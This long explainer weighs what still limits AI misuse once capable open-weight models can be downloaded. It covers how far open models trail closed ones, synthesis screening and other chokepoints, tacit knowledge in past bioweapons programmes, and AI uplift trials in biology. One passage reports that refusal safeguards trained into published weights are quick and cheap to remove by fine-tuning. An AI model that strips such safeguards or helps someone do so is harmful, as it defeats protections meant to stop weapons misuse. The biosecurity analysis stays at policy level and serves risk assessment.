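# What still limits the harmful use of AI once capable models are free to download

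## What does a harmful project still need once it has the model?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model that anyone can download, run and modify, because its developer publishes the weights, the numbers set in training that make up the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so outsiders can use the model only through the developer's own service. The strongest public models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are closed. Other companies, most of them Chinese, publish open-weight models that reach similar test scores some months later.

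"Open" here is a weaker standard than "open source". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of sixteen notable open releases included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires. This hardly matters for misuse, since a person can use and alter a finished model without being able to rebuild it.

Open-weight models have large benefits. A hospital or a small firm can run one without sending its data to anybody, and researchers can study how it works inside. But if everyone can have the model, access to it no longer limits who can do harm, and any remaining protection has to come from the other inputs. An input is anything a project needs besides the intention: knowledge, skill, materials, equipment, data, computing power and access to targets. A downloaded model supplies a good deal of the knowledge but rather little of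 some other inputs.

### Why nobody can recall a published model

The developer of a closed model can log what people ask, filter the answers, ban accounts, repair failed safeguards, or withdraw the model, because it runs on computers the developer controls. Publishing a model ends that control, because people can then keep copies on private machines that no one monitors and pass them on to others.

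*Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, says that an open-weight system "cannot be rolled back" after release. It adds that halting downloads can still slow the system's spread, and that a developer can make a harmful model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. Both measures help a little, but neither removes copies that people have already saved.

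Safeguards inside the model are also weak protection. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but this training works by setting the model's weights, which anyone who has them can change by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised set of data). AISI's researchers found that current safeguards of this kind are quick and cheap to undo. Once the developer publishes the model, it therefore has little control over who uses it and for what.

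### How far behind are the open models?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed models between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for models) into one score. For each day of the period, it found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. Under a stricter test, which required the open model to score higher than the closed one, the average lag was six months.

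In October 2025 Epoch AI had put the average gap since January 2023 at three and a half months, and its 90% confidence interval ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The later figure of four months is well within that interval, so it is poor evidence that open models are falling further behind. The gap also varies a great deal. It closed completely for a while in 2024, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B scored as well as the best closed model.

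The lag on any given day depends on who released a model last. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

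A project limited to cheap hardware has to wait some months longer for a given level of capability. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that one top-end gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the best closed models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The average lag ranged from 6.3 to 12.4 months across four benchmarks. Epoch AI warned that the lag in real use may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks.

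The estimate for a gaming card applies only to small models. Such a card can hold roughly 40 billion weights, assuming each takes about half a byte and the remaining memory holds the text in progress. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. At half a byte each, they would fill the memory of nearly fifty cards. In September 2026 Mozilla found that the best model for a single graphics processor scored 23 points below the leader on a widely used index, while the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below. Someone who downloads the largest models still has to find or rent a lot of computing power to run them.

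The averages can also miss the strongest models, because Epoch AI can score only models with enough public test results, and the leading companies do not always release their best. Anthropic, for example, announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but at first gave it only to selected defenders of computer systems. The true lag between the best open-weight model and the best model in existence is therefore longer than the published one, by an amount that outsiders cannot measure.

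Public benchmarks also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, analysed 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. This is probably because developers of open models train, on purpose or by accident, on material close to the public tests. Part of the difference may be an artefact of the testing, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse than the originals.

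An average over many skills may be a poor guide to the one skill that a defender cares about. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that in mid-2026 these models trailed the frontier in hacking ability by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure came from separate, narrow tasks and the 7-month figure from simulated attacks with many steps. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at launch on the general index that Raschka used, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British institute and its American counterpart, placed it well below the leading closed models on cyber tasks.

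All these figures measure how old a capability was when an open-weight model matched it, so they cannot show how long today's best capability will stay closed. UK AISI made this point about Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. The wait for an open-weight match turned out to be ordinary. By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai also had strong abilities of the kind Anthropic had announced with Mythos Preview five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and has a commercial interest in the subject, but an independent estimate is close to theirs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave the Z.ai model a cyber score of 160, against 165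 for Mythos Preview and 162 for GPT-5.5, and put the lag at six to seven months.

The estimates differ by a factor of two or more, and they do not settle whether the gap is growing. The disagreement matters less for designing defences, because every current estimate is below a year, except for some models small enough to run on a gaming card. Keeping a model closed can give defenders months to prepare for misuse of its capabilities, but they should not count on more.

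### Success as a product of steps

Suppose that a harmful project succeeds only if four things all go right. The people involved must know what to do, carry it out properly, get the materials, and deliver the result to a target. The chances below are invented and describe no real weapon or attack:

- knowledge: 0.2
- execution: 0.1
- materials: 0.3
- delivery: 0.2

If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole project succeeds is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.0012, or about one in 830.

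If these people get a model that is an excellent teacher, and their chance for knowledge rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the product becomes 0.0054, or about one in 185. That is a serious increase, 4.5 times the earlier figure, but the project still fails more than 99 times in 100. Even perfect knowledge would raise the total only to 0.006. In general, perfecting one step alone, if that step has chance *p*, multiplies the total by at most 1/*p*. That maximum is five for knowledge and ten for execution, the weakest step in the example.

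This is the main reason to doubt that a model which answers every question must lead to disaster. It is also easy to misuse, because the fivefold limit holds only if AI improves nothing but knowledge. A model that can look at a photograph of a failed attempt and explain the fault may improve execution as well. If execution rises to 0.3 along with the better knowledge, the total is 0.0162, or 13.5 times the starting point. If both were perfect, the total would be fifty times the starting point.

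The number of people who try matters as much as each one's chance of success. The last column of the table gives the chance that at least one of a hundred separate groups succeeds if each makes one attempt.

| Invented case | Chance for one attempt | Multiple of the start | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, no AI | 0.0012 | 1 | 11% |
| Knowledge rises to 0.9 | 0.0054 | 4.5 | 42% |
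| Knowledge is perfect | 0.0060 | 5 | 45% |
| Knowledge 0.9 and execution 0.3 | 0.0162 | 13.5 | 80% |
| As above, but a control cuts materials to 0.03 | 0.0016 | 1.35 | 15% |

Suppose that ten groups would have tried without AI and that a hundred try with it because the project now looks feasible. If AI improves only their knowledge, the expected number of successes rises from 0.012 to 0.54, a factor of 45, although each group's chance of success rises by a factor of only 4.5. The newcomers would probably be less able than the original ten, so 45 is too high, but the total would still rise by a factor of more than 4.5. The increase in attempts matters most for offences such as fraud, where an attempt costs little and one person can make thousands.

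Multiplying the steps together also helps the defender. In the last row of the table, a control that makes materials ten times harder to get cancels nearly all of what AI added to the other two steps. The defender needs only one step to stay hard, as long as that step is separate from the others and cannot be bypassed.

The steps in a harmful project are seldom independent, because the same people tend to be good at several of them. Suppose one person in ten has full knowledge and full practical skill, and nobody else has any practical skill. The average chance of success is then 0.1 for execution, and it can still be 0.2 for knowledge if some of the unskilled people know what to do. If the remaining steps together have a 0.06 chance of success, multiplying the averages gives an overall chance of 0.0012. The actual average across the group is 0.006, because the skilled people also have the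 knowledge. A model that taught everyone everything would not raise that figure, since the skilled people already had the knowledge and everyone else would still be unable to carry out the work. Correlated abilities therefore make the starting risk higher than the product of the averages, and they may make the effect of better knowledge smaller.

People can also retry a failed step. If each try at execution has a 0.1 chance of working, the chance that at least one of five independent tries works is about 0.41. Real retries help less than this, because people who fail for lack of skill will often fail the same way again unless something or someone can explain what went wrong. Time, money and spare materials limit the number of tries, which is one reason a well-funded group differs from a lone individual even when both have the same model.

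The product covers only one route to a goal. If a second route avoids the hardest step, its chance of success has to be added, and a control on the first route loses some of its value. The calculation also leaves out how much harm a success would do. It can help identify which shortage matters, but its output is not a forecast.

### Compared with what?

The table begins with a case without AI because a risk that existed anyway is not a result of AI. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the extra risk that open models bring beyond what people could already do with closed models or older technology, such as a search engine. It proposes that anyone assessing a danger should describe the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, show evidence of what open models add, ask how easily society could defend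 against the addition, and state the assumptions. The paper applied this framework to published work on misuse and found that much of it lacked the comparison with existing risk, and that for several kinds of misuse the evidence was too thin to say how much risk open models added.

In the invented example, better knowledge raises the chance of success from 0.0012 to 0.0054, so the marginal risk from AI as a whole is 0.0042. The marginal risk from a single decision to publish a model's weights can be smaller. If a closed model with safeguards would already have raised knowledge to 0.4, the chance of success without any open-weight model would be 0.0024, and publishing the weights would add only 0.0030.

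The second kind of comparison can let every release pass while the total risk keeps rising, because each new model only has to be no more than a little more dangerous than the one before. If the risk goes from 0.2 to 0.4, then to 0.6 and then to 0.9, no step more than doubles it, yet the final risk is 4.5 times the first. It is safer to judge what AI has changed against a fixed starting point, which is what people could do without AI.

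Experiments usually measure something narrower, called uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with only the internet or other existing resources. A large uplift on one step can add little to the chance that the whole project succeeds. In the example, the chance of getting the necessary knowledge rises by 70 percentage points, but the chance of success rises by less than half a point. Whether that increase is tolerable depends on how many people try and how bad a success would be.

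### From bottleneck to chokepoint

A bottleneck is the input whose shortage currently limits what a project can achieve. In the starting case it is execution, but the bottleneck can change. Once knowledge is at 0.9 and execution at 0.3, delivery is the weakest step, and more help with laboratory technique would add less than help with reaching a target. Evidence that a shortage stopped people five years ago therefore does not show that it still does.

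A bottleneck protects people even if nobody manages it, but nobody can strengthen it at will. A chokepoint is a bottleneck that someone can watch or control because it passes through few hands. Tacit knowledge, which is know-how that is hard to write down and usually learned by practice or from other people, can be a severe bottleneck but useless as a chokepoint, because a great many scientists and technicians have it. Made-to-order DNA is easier to control because customers buy it from companies, which can check what someone is ordering and who they are, a practice called synthesis screening.

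Five tests help to tell whether a chokepoint is likely to hold:

1. The project cannot succeed without the input. If the input only saves time, controlling it causes delay, which may be worth having but is not prevention.
2. There is no easy substitute. This includes older equipment, a different method, and anything that people can make for themselves.
3. The input passes through few hands. Ten suppliers can agree on a rule and an inspector can visit them all, which is not true of ten thousand.
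4. Someone can observe it. A sale, a shipment or a payment leaves a record, whereas reading and practising at home usually do not.
5. Someone can control it at a cost that legitimate users will bear. If honest buyers have to wait for months or pay double, they will press for exemptions or go elsewhere, and the control will weaken.

An input that fails one test may still be worth controlling, but the failed test shows where the control is going to fail. The second and third tests need repeating because prices fall, patents expire and new suppliers enter the market. A chokepoint that passes all five tests today can fail those two within a few years, even if the rules don't change.

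The weights of a closed model meet the criteria on this list fairly well. A few companies hold them, the companies can see how customers use the model, and most customers accept some monitoring as a condition of service. However, anyone a company turns away can use an open-weight model some months older. Publishing the weights immediately removes the remaining protection, because any number of people can hold copies, the developer has no record of how they are used, and no one can refuse access. Any chokepoint then has to be in one of the other inputs.

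## Why is practical laboratory skill hard to pass on?

People who doubt that a downloaded model makes anyone dangerous usually point to tacit knowledge. The term comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who in *The Tacit Dimension* (reissued in 2009) started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". The usual example is riding a bicycle. Nobody learns to ride from a manual, and most riders could not explain how they keep their balance.

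Harry Collins, a sociologist, met the same problem in the early 1970s, when he studied how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser. As Collins recalls in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the process was more like learning a language than collecting pieces of information. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, later separated three kinds of tacit knowledge:

- Relational knowledge is what people could write down but have not. Someone may be keeping a secret, or an expert may not realise that a newcomer needs to be told.
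- Somatic knowledge is in the body, like a cyclist's balance.
- Collective knowledge belongs to a society, and people pick it up by living among others who have it. Examples are the rules of a language and the sense of how to cycle through traffic.

Learners cannot easily tell these kinds of knowledge apart, because they usually acquire each by spending time with someone who has it. Collins admits that he mixed them up in his earlier writing. Much of what the laser builders had to learn turned out to be relational knowledge.

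The distinction matters for AI because relational knowledge can be written down, and a model trained on that text can then repeat it to anyone. A beginner can also keep questioning a model until it supplies a missing detail, which few busy experts would tolerate. Revill and Jefferson, in a paper posted online in 2023, argue that information and communications technology has already eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. Somatic skill is harder to convey in text, because even someone who has read a perfect description of balancing still has to practise.

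Writers on weapons programmes often discuss knowledge held by a group much smaller than a society. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University describes communal knowledge, which a team builds by working on a project together. No single member has all of it, and it tends to disappear when the team splits up. Being able to advise every member of a team does not make a model a substitute for the team.

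### Can a country forget how to make a weapon?

Knowledge that exists only in people should disappear with them. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if nuclear weapons designers stopped work and trained no successors, the weapons would "in an important (though qualified) sense" have been uninvented. A later generation would have to repeat something like the original invention.

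Mackenzie and Spinardi drew on history and on interviews with bomb designers. Physicists on the wartime Manhattan Project expected design to be the easy part once they had the nuclear material, and one advised a colleague not to join the design laboratory because its task was too simple. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff. In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full support, but they still needed four years to copy it. Mackenzie and Spinardi noted in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that this was slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several British scientists had worked on it.

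These delays are weaker evidence than they seem because both countries also had to produce the nuclear material, in the Soviet case just after a ruinous war. It is therefore unclear how much of the time went into rebuilding skill. A later American case better isolates the loss of skill. In the early 2000s, after many specialists had retired, the government ran into technical problems and rising costs when it tried to reproduce a material for its Trident missile warheads, according to Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a set of reviews of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's work.

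MacKenzie and Spinardi did not rule out that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude nuclear device fairly quickly, and they thought South Africa had done so to some extent. The skill that decays is mainly the skill of making refined, dependable devices, so someone with lower standards may need less of it.

### Why well-funded programmes fell short

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made a similar case for biology in a 2012 article, *Barriers to Bioweapons*, and a 2014 book with the same main title. The book compares the bioweapons programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult. According to a *New Scientist* review quoted in Pandora Report's *GMU Biodefense Published*, the programmes fell well short of their aims despite billions of dollars in spending.

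She argues that money, equipment and qualified staff were not enough. Results also depended on whether an organisation let people learn from one another, kept them together for years and combined their work. Outside conditions mattered too, including foreign help and the priority leaders gave the programme.

The Soviet Union invested more than the United States in bioweapons facilities and research. But secrecy rules kept its scientists from talking to colleagues, even inside their own laboratories. Political overseers, some from the KGB, reported on their progress. Some scientists falsified results, and others followed orders they knew would fail. *Exploiting the Challenges to Bioweapons Development* (Nolan, 2016), a review of the book, adds that success rates improved in the few cases where the government let scientists communicate more openly.

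Bioweapons work was slow to transfer to new people and places. In the 1970s the Soviet authorities opened an institute and staffed it with leading specialists from a nearby university. Even with trainers from an older institute, the specialists needed about five years to acquire weapons expertise, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley said in Hear This Idea's interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. American scientists, who had no such trainers, told her that it had taken them about two decades. A Soviet plant in Kazakhstan received extensive written protocols for a weapon designed in Russia, but took five years to produce it. Scientists from the design institute had to come and work beside the staff, and the final product still differed from the original.

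Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes the Soviet programme as a case of "failed integration". It started twenty years before the American one, but by the 1960s the two had achieved about the same. It expanded enormously in its last two decades and still did not produce the new kinds of weapon it was meant to develop.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley judges that Iraq never had a working biological weapon. The country began with a reasonably strong scientific base, but the regime replaced professional scientists with Ba'ath Party loyalists. She blames the failure on the resulting lack of expertise, together with violent political interference, interruptions, secrecy and poor organisation.

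Aum Shinrikyo had more money and stability than most terrorist groups, and by one account it operated more like a state. Worried about security, it moved its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji and lost know-how in the process. Its biological programme failed before producing a weapon. The cult's leader speculated that American talk about how easy biological weapons were to make was a trick to lure terrorists into trying. Although its biological programme failed, the cult carried out a deadly chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

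How much these histories prove depends on what counts as success. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who reviewed the book for the roundtable, objected that it never sets a clear test. Armies want weapons that behave predictably on a battlefield, but a group that only wants to kill does not need that. Hymans pointed to an accidental release from a Soviet plant in 1979, when the weapon was, by the book's account, still years from large-scale testing. He thought the release might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had blown towards the town. He also noted that South Africa's programme, which the book counts as a failure, did supply the assassination weapons that were its main task.

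Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered that she meant a weapon, complete with a means of delivery, that can cause mass casualties. By that definition, the American and Soviet programmes succeeded and the other three did not. Hymans also asked how such a badly run Soviet programme produced weapons at all. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley credits certain facility directors and politicians who found ways around the system. But if a few capable people can make up for a bad organisation, bad organisation is a less reliable protection than the book's main argument suggests.

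### The reply from SecureBio

In October 2026 scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, argued that "tacit knowledge" had become too broad a term to be useful. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues (2026) say that people use it for everything from handling a pipette to an expert's diagnosis of a failure that nobody has seen before, and that grouping these skills together makes the barrier look higher than it is. They sort laboratory skills by how long each takes to learn, with estimates based on about sixty years of combined laboratory experience.

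| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Running a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

Jia and colleagues argue that basic laboratory skills are within ordinary people's reach, citing how many people already have them. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. About 7,500 students, including high-school pupils, take part each year in iGEM, an engineering biology competition, and some teenagers do experiments in home laboratories. Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a barrier for beginners, because it takes years to develop and usually requires a mentor. But they believe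 that some routes to harm need only basic skills, so they warn against treating inexperience as a security measure.

The two sides contradict each other less than the title of the SecureBio article implies. The slow Soviet transfers mostly involved the skills in the last two rows of the table, while most of the evidence from students and amateurs concerns the first three. Jia and colleagues also discuss only whether a beginner can complete laboratory procedures. A beginner who can might still be far from a working weapon, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts every stage up to that point.

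### How much can the evidence on each side support?

Five programmes are a very small sample, and only three were small programmes, the kind that matters most here. All three failed by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's definition. If they were independent attempts with the same chance of success, three failures in a row would happen about one time in twenty even if that chance were as high as 63%. Ruling out a chance above 5% with 95% confidence would take 59 failures and no successes.

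The sample is also selective, because historians can study only programmes that came to light, and many groups may never have tried. Philip Egert, another of the roundtable's reviewers, observed that terrorist groups weigh an uncertain weapon years away against explosives that work now. We cannot tell from a group's choice of explosives whether it could have mastered the biology. The known programmes also suffered from purges, fear and rivalry, which a small, willing group might avoid, though it would lack their staff and money.

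Expert opinion depends on how the question is asked. When Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make a biological weapon, he first told her it was easy. She had him go through the work stage by stage, and by the end he had decided it was not so simple. Former American weapons scientists changed their minds in the same way. Experts forget how much they know, as one would expect from Collins's idea of relational knowledge. But the requirements they listed came from state programmes and may include things a cruder project could do without.

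SecureBio's headcounts have the opposite weakness. They count graduates, which leaves out students who gave up, and students have teachers, working equipment and colleagues who notice their mistakes. Their success shows that teaching works, but it doesn't show that an untrained person can finish a long project alone.

Longer projects are more likely to fail because errors accumulate. In a hypothetical ten-step project, a beginner who gets each step right 80% of the time has an 11% chance of completing all ten. Better technique that raises the success rate for each step to 85% increases that chance to 20%. If the beginner stays at 80% but can recognise a failed step and make one more independent attempt at it, the chance is 66%. In this example, recognising and understanding failures therefore helps much more than better technique.

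This is also where the two sides disagree most about AI. Jia and colleagues think that people learn to spot common failures within months. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that beginners cannot tell whether a model's advice is right, because judging it takes the knowledge they lack. Her argument was stronger when models were often wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models in a 2025 trial frequently gave incorrect advice, so more than a lack of tacit knowledge held the beginners back. If a model's advice is reliable, a beginner has less need to judge it, though someone still has to notice what is happening at the bench and describe it correctly.

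The headcounts also show that a great many people already have basic laboratory skills. Defenders cannot rely on inexperience to stop these people.

This skill is too common to serve as a chokepoint, but authorities can still interrupt a group that is trying to build expertise. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley finds that even the prospect of an inspection or a police visit has made programmes stop work, move equipment and destroy documents. She wants members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, to add the on-site inspections it lacks. Interruption probably harms a team that depends on shared know-how more than a trained person working alone.

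### What would separate the two views?

The most useful experiment would follow untrained people through a long, harmless project with many linked steps. Each person would work individually for months, some with written instructions only, some with AI and some with a human mentor. Recent biology graduates would do the same project for comparison. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, many beginners will learn the separate techniques but fail to finish, and a mentor will help them far more than a model. If SecureBio is right, beginners without a mentor should come close to the graduates within a few months, at least where the work needs only routine skill.

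The researchers would need to record why each person failed. A slip of the hand, an unnoticed mistake and bad advice need different remedies, and a better model may fix only some of these problems. The researchers would also have to repeat the experiment as the tools change. Automated laboratories, for example, can reduce the know-how their users need, as Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*.

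Researchers could gather further evidence from ordinary science by counting how often a laboratory gets another group's published method to work from the text alone and how often it needs a visit. They could then test whether AI reduces the need for visits. Historians could compare the weapons programmes with civilian projects of similar size and difficulty. If open, well-managed projects took just as long to move a process to a new site, secrecy and bad management would explain less of the Soviet delays than Ben Ouagrham-Gormley believes, and the difficulty of the work would explain more.

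## How much have AI models helped people in biology trials?

In an uplift trial, one group gets an AI model and the internet, a similar group gets the internet alone, and researchers compare how well both do the same task. In a randomised trial, people are assigned to the groups by chance, so ability and motivation should be much the same in both, and a large difference in results probably comes from the AI.

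Most evidence about AI and biology comes from cheaper tests, in which researchers question the model itself and mark its answers. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about laboratory problems, the best model scored 43.8%, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field. Such a score shows that the model can answer a well-put question. Only a trial with people can test whether an untrained user can think of the question, notice when the answer is wrong and then do the work by hand.

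### Trials of planning

In the first controlled trials, participants produced written plans. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published a study in which 15 teams planned a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model from summer 2023. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (P = 0.64). The P value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large if the AI had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. RAND's researchers suspected that differences in skill between the teams mattered more than the model did.

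OpenAI ran a larger study the same year, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4, and the experts' version refused fewer requests. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with the model scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with the model scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models they tested are about three years old.

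In Anthropic's 2025 planning trial, by contrast, people with its Claude Opus 4 model scored 2.53 times as high as people with the internet alone, and people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. The finding contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The paper also notes that earlier uplift studies were extremely small, with as few as 8 to 10 participants. In a group of that size, one or two unusually able people can change the average a lot.

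Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked for Amazon at the time of the study, tried to make such trials easier to compare. They recruited people with a little relevant education, which for the biology tasks meant at least one college course but no finished degree. One group planned without a model and revised the plan with one the next day, another planned without a model, and a third had a model from the start. The three groups let the researchers separate help with writing a plan from help with improving one. Experts then marked the plans without knowing which group each came from. Some plans written with the model matched an expert teacher's standard of instruction, but the researchers did not confirm a material uplift in biology, only in one of the other three weapons domains they studied.

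A developer deciding whether to publish a model may ask only whether it is more helpful than those already available. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of this kind, in which novices had five hours to write a plan with either the company's Beam model or the open-weight Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model offered material uplift. However, comparing two models cannot show how much either helps beyond what the internet already offers, and the company says that the sample was too small for statistical significance and included one significant outlier. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for its more capable models.

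All these trials measure knowledge. Experts grade each plan by estimating whether it would work, which doesn't show whether its writer could carry it out.

### At the laboratory bench

Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology, ran the largest trial of practical laboratory work. The trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions from late June to late August 2025. Four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, so many already knew some biology.

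The trial had five tasks, three of which formed the core workflow. All five consisted of routine laboratory steps, done with low-risk materials in a fully equipped laboratory. Participants received a goal for each task and had to find a method themselves, choose what they needed from a stock list and work out how to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked. The AI group could use the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

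Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core workflow (P = 0.759). If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the AI group would occur by chance about three times in four.

| Task | Completed with AI | Completed with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 82% | 78% |
| Core task A | 69% | 55% |
| Core task B | 16% | 18% |
| Core task C | 18% | 12% |
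| Extra task | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group had the higher completion rate in four of the five tasks. The difference was closest to significant in core task A (P = 0.059), which the AI group also finished about six days sooner on average and with fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group completed that task, against 63% of the other group, a significant difference (P = 0.025). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because AI may have affected who kept attending, and comparing several tasks in two ways will sometimes produce a significant difference by chance.

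Hong and colleagues also measured how far people got before they stopped. They divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people had to complete the earlier steps to reach the later ones, so a lead at the start of a task carries through the rest. A statistical model that accounted for the order of the steps gave a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. These are probabilities that AI helped at all, and they don't measure how much it helped.

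To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers combined all five tasks in an analysis they designed after seeing the results. It suggests that AI multiplies the chance of completing a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a chance about a quarter lower with AI to one more than two and a half times as high.

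### Why nine completions settle so little

Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, and assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core workflow. Far fewer did. At the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) and about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

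The internet group had five completions. The AI group would have needed 13, a completion rate more than two and a half times as high, for a statistically significant advantage. Two more completions would have put the AI group slightly ahead. The trial is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not transform what beginners could do, but it does little to rule out a doubling of their completion rate.

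Active Site attributes the low total to participants having to succeed at all three tasks. If the tasks were independent, multiplying the rates in the table would give about 2% for the AI group and 1% for the internet group. The actual rate was roughly three times that for the AI group and five times that for the internet group, partly because participants could start core task C only after finishing core task A. The rest of the difference is probably because the same people tended to do well at several tasks, and a few capable beginners succeeded at all three whether or not they had AI.

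A much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory shows the same problem in a more extreme form. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), ten employees without laboratory experience attempted a three-day task of routine laboratory steps. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet. Three of these five finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without AI. The paper reports totals of four and three after a second attempt, but its description of the second attempts adds up to only two for the group without AI.

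Even if the published totals are right, they are weak evidence about whether AI helped. If seven of the ten people succeeded, chance alone would put at least four of those seven in the AI group half the time. Staff also helped anyone who was stuck, so the totals do not show what either group could have done without that help. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the trial a pilot and do not claim that its results are statistically significant.

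### What the forecasters expected

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the Active Site results before they were known. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core workflow. Most forecasters overestimated both what beginners could do without AI and how much AI would add.

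The 17 virologists in the survey were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%. The 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 8% and 16%, and the 30 biosecurity experts were in between. The groups are small, and Parry and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from one result. But the virologists' mistake is what one would expect if experts forget how much they had to learn.

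The surprising result changed the forecasters' views of risk only a little. They also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars of damage. Among the 65 who answered a second survey after learning the results, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 did not change their estimate. This small change is reasonable because the trial tested only one input. If a future trial found a large uplift, with 25% succeeding with AI and 5% without, the forecasters said their median estimate would rise to 0.7%.

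They expected little change soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of an AI group would complete the core workflow if somebody repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts assume that whatever held the AI group back in 2025 would diminish slowly. Nobody had published a close study of why the group failed when the forecasts were made.

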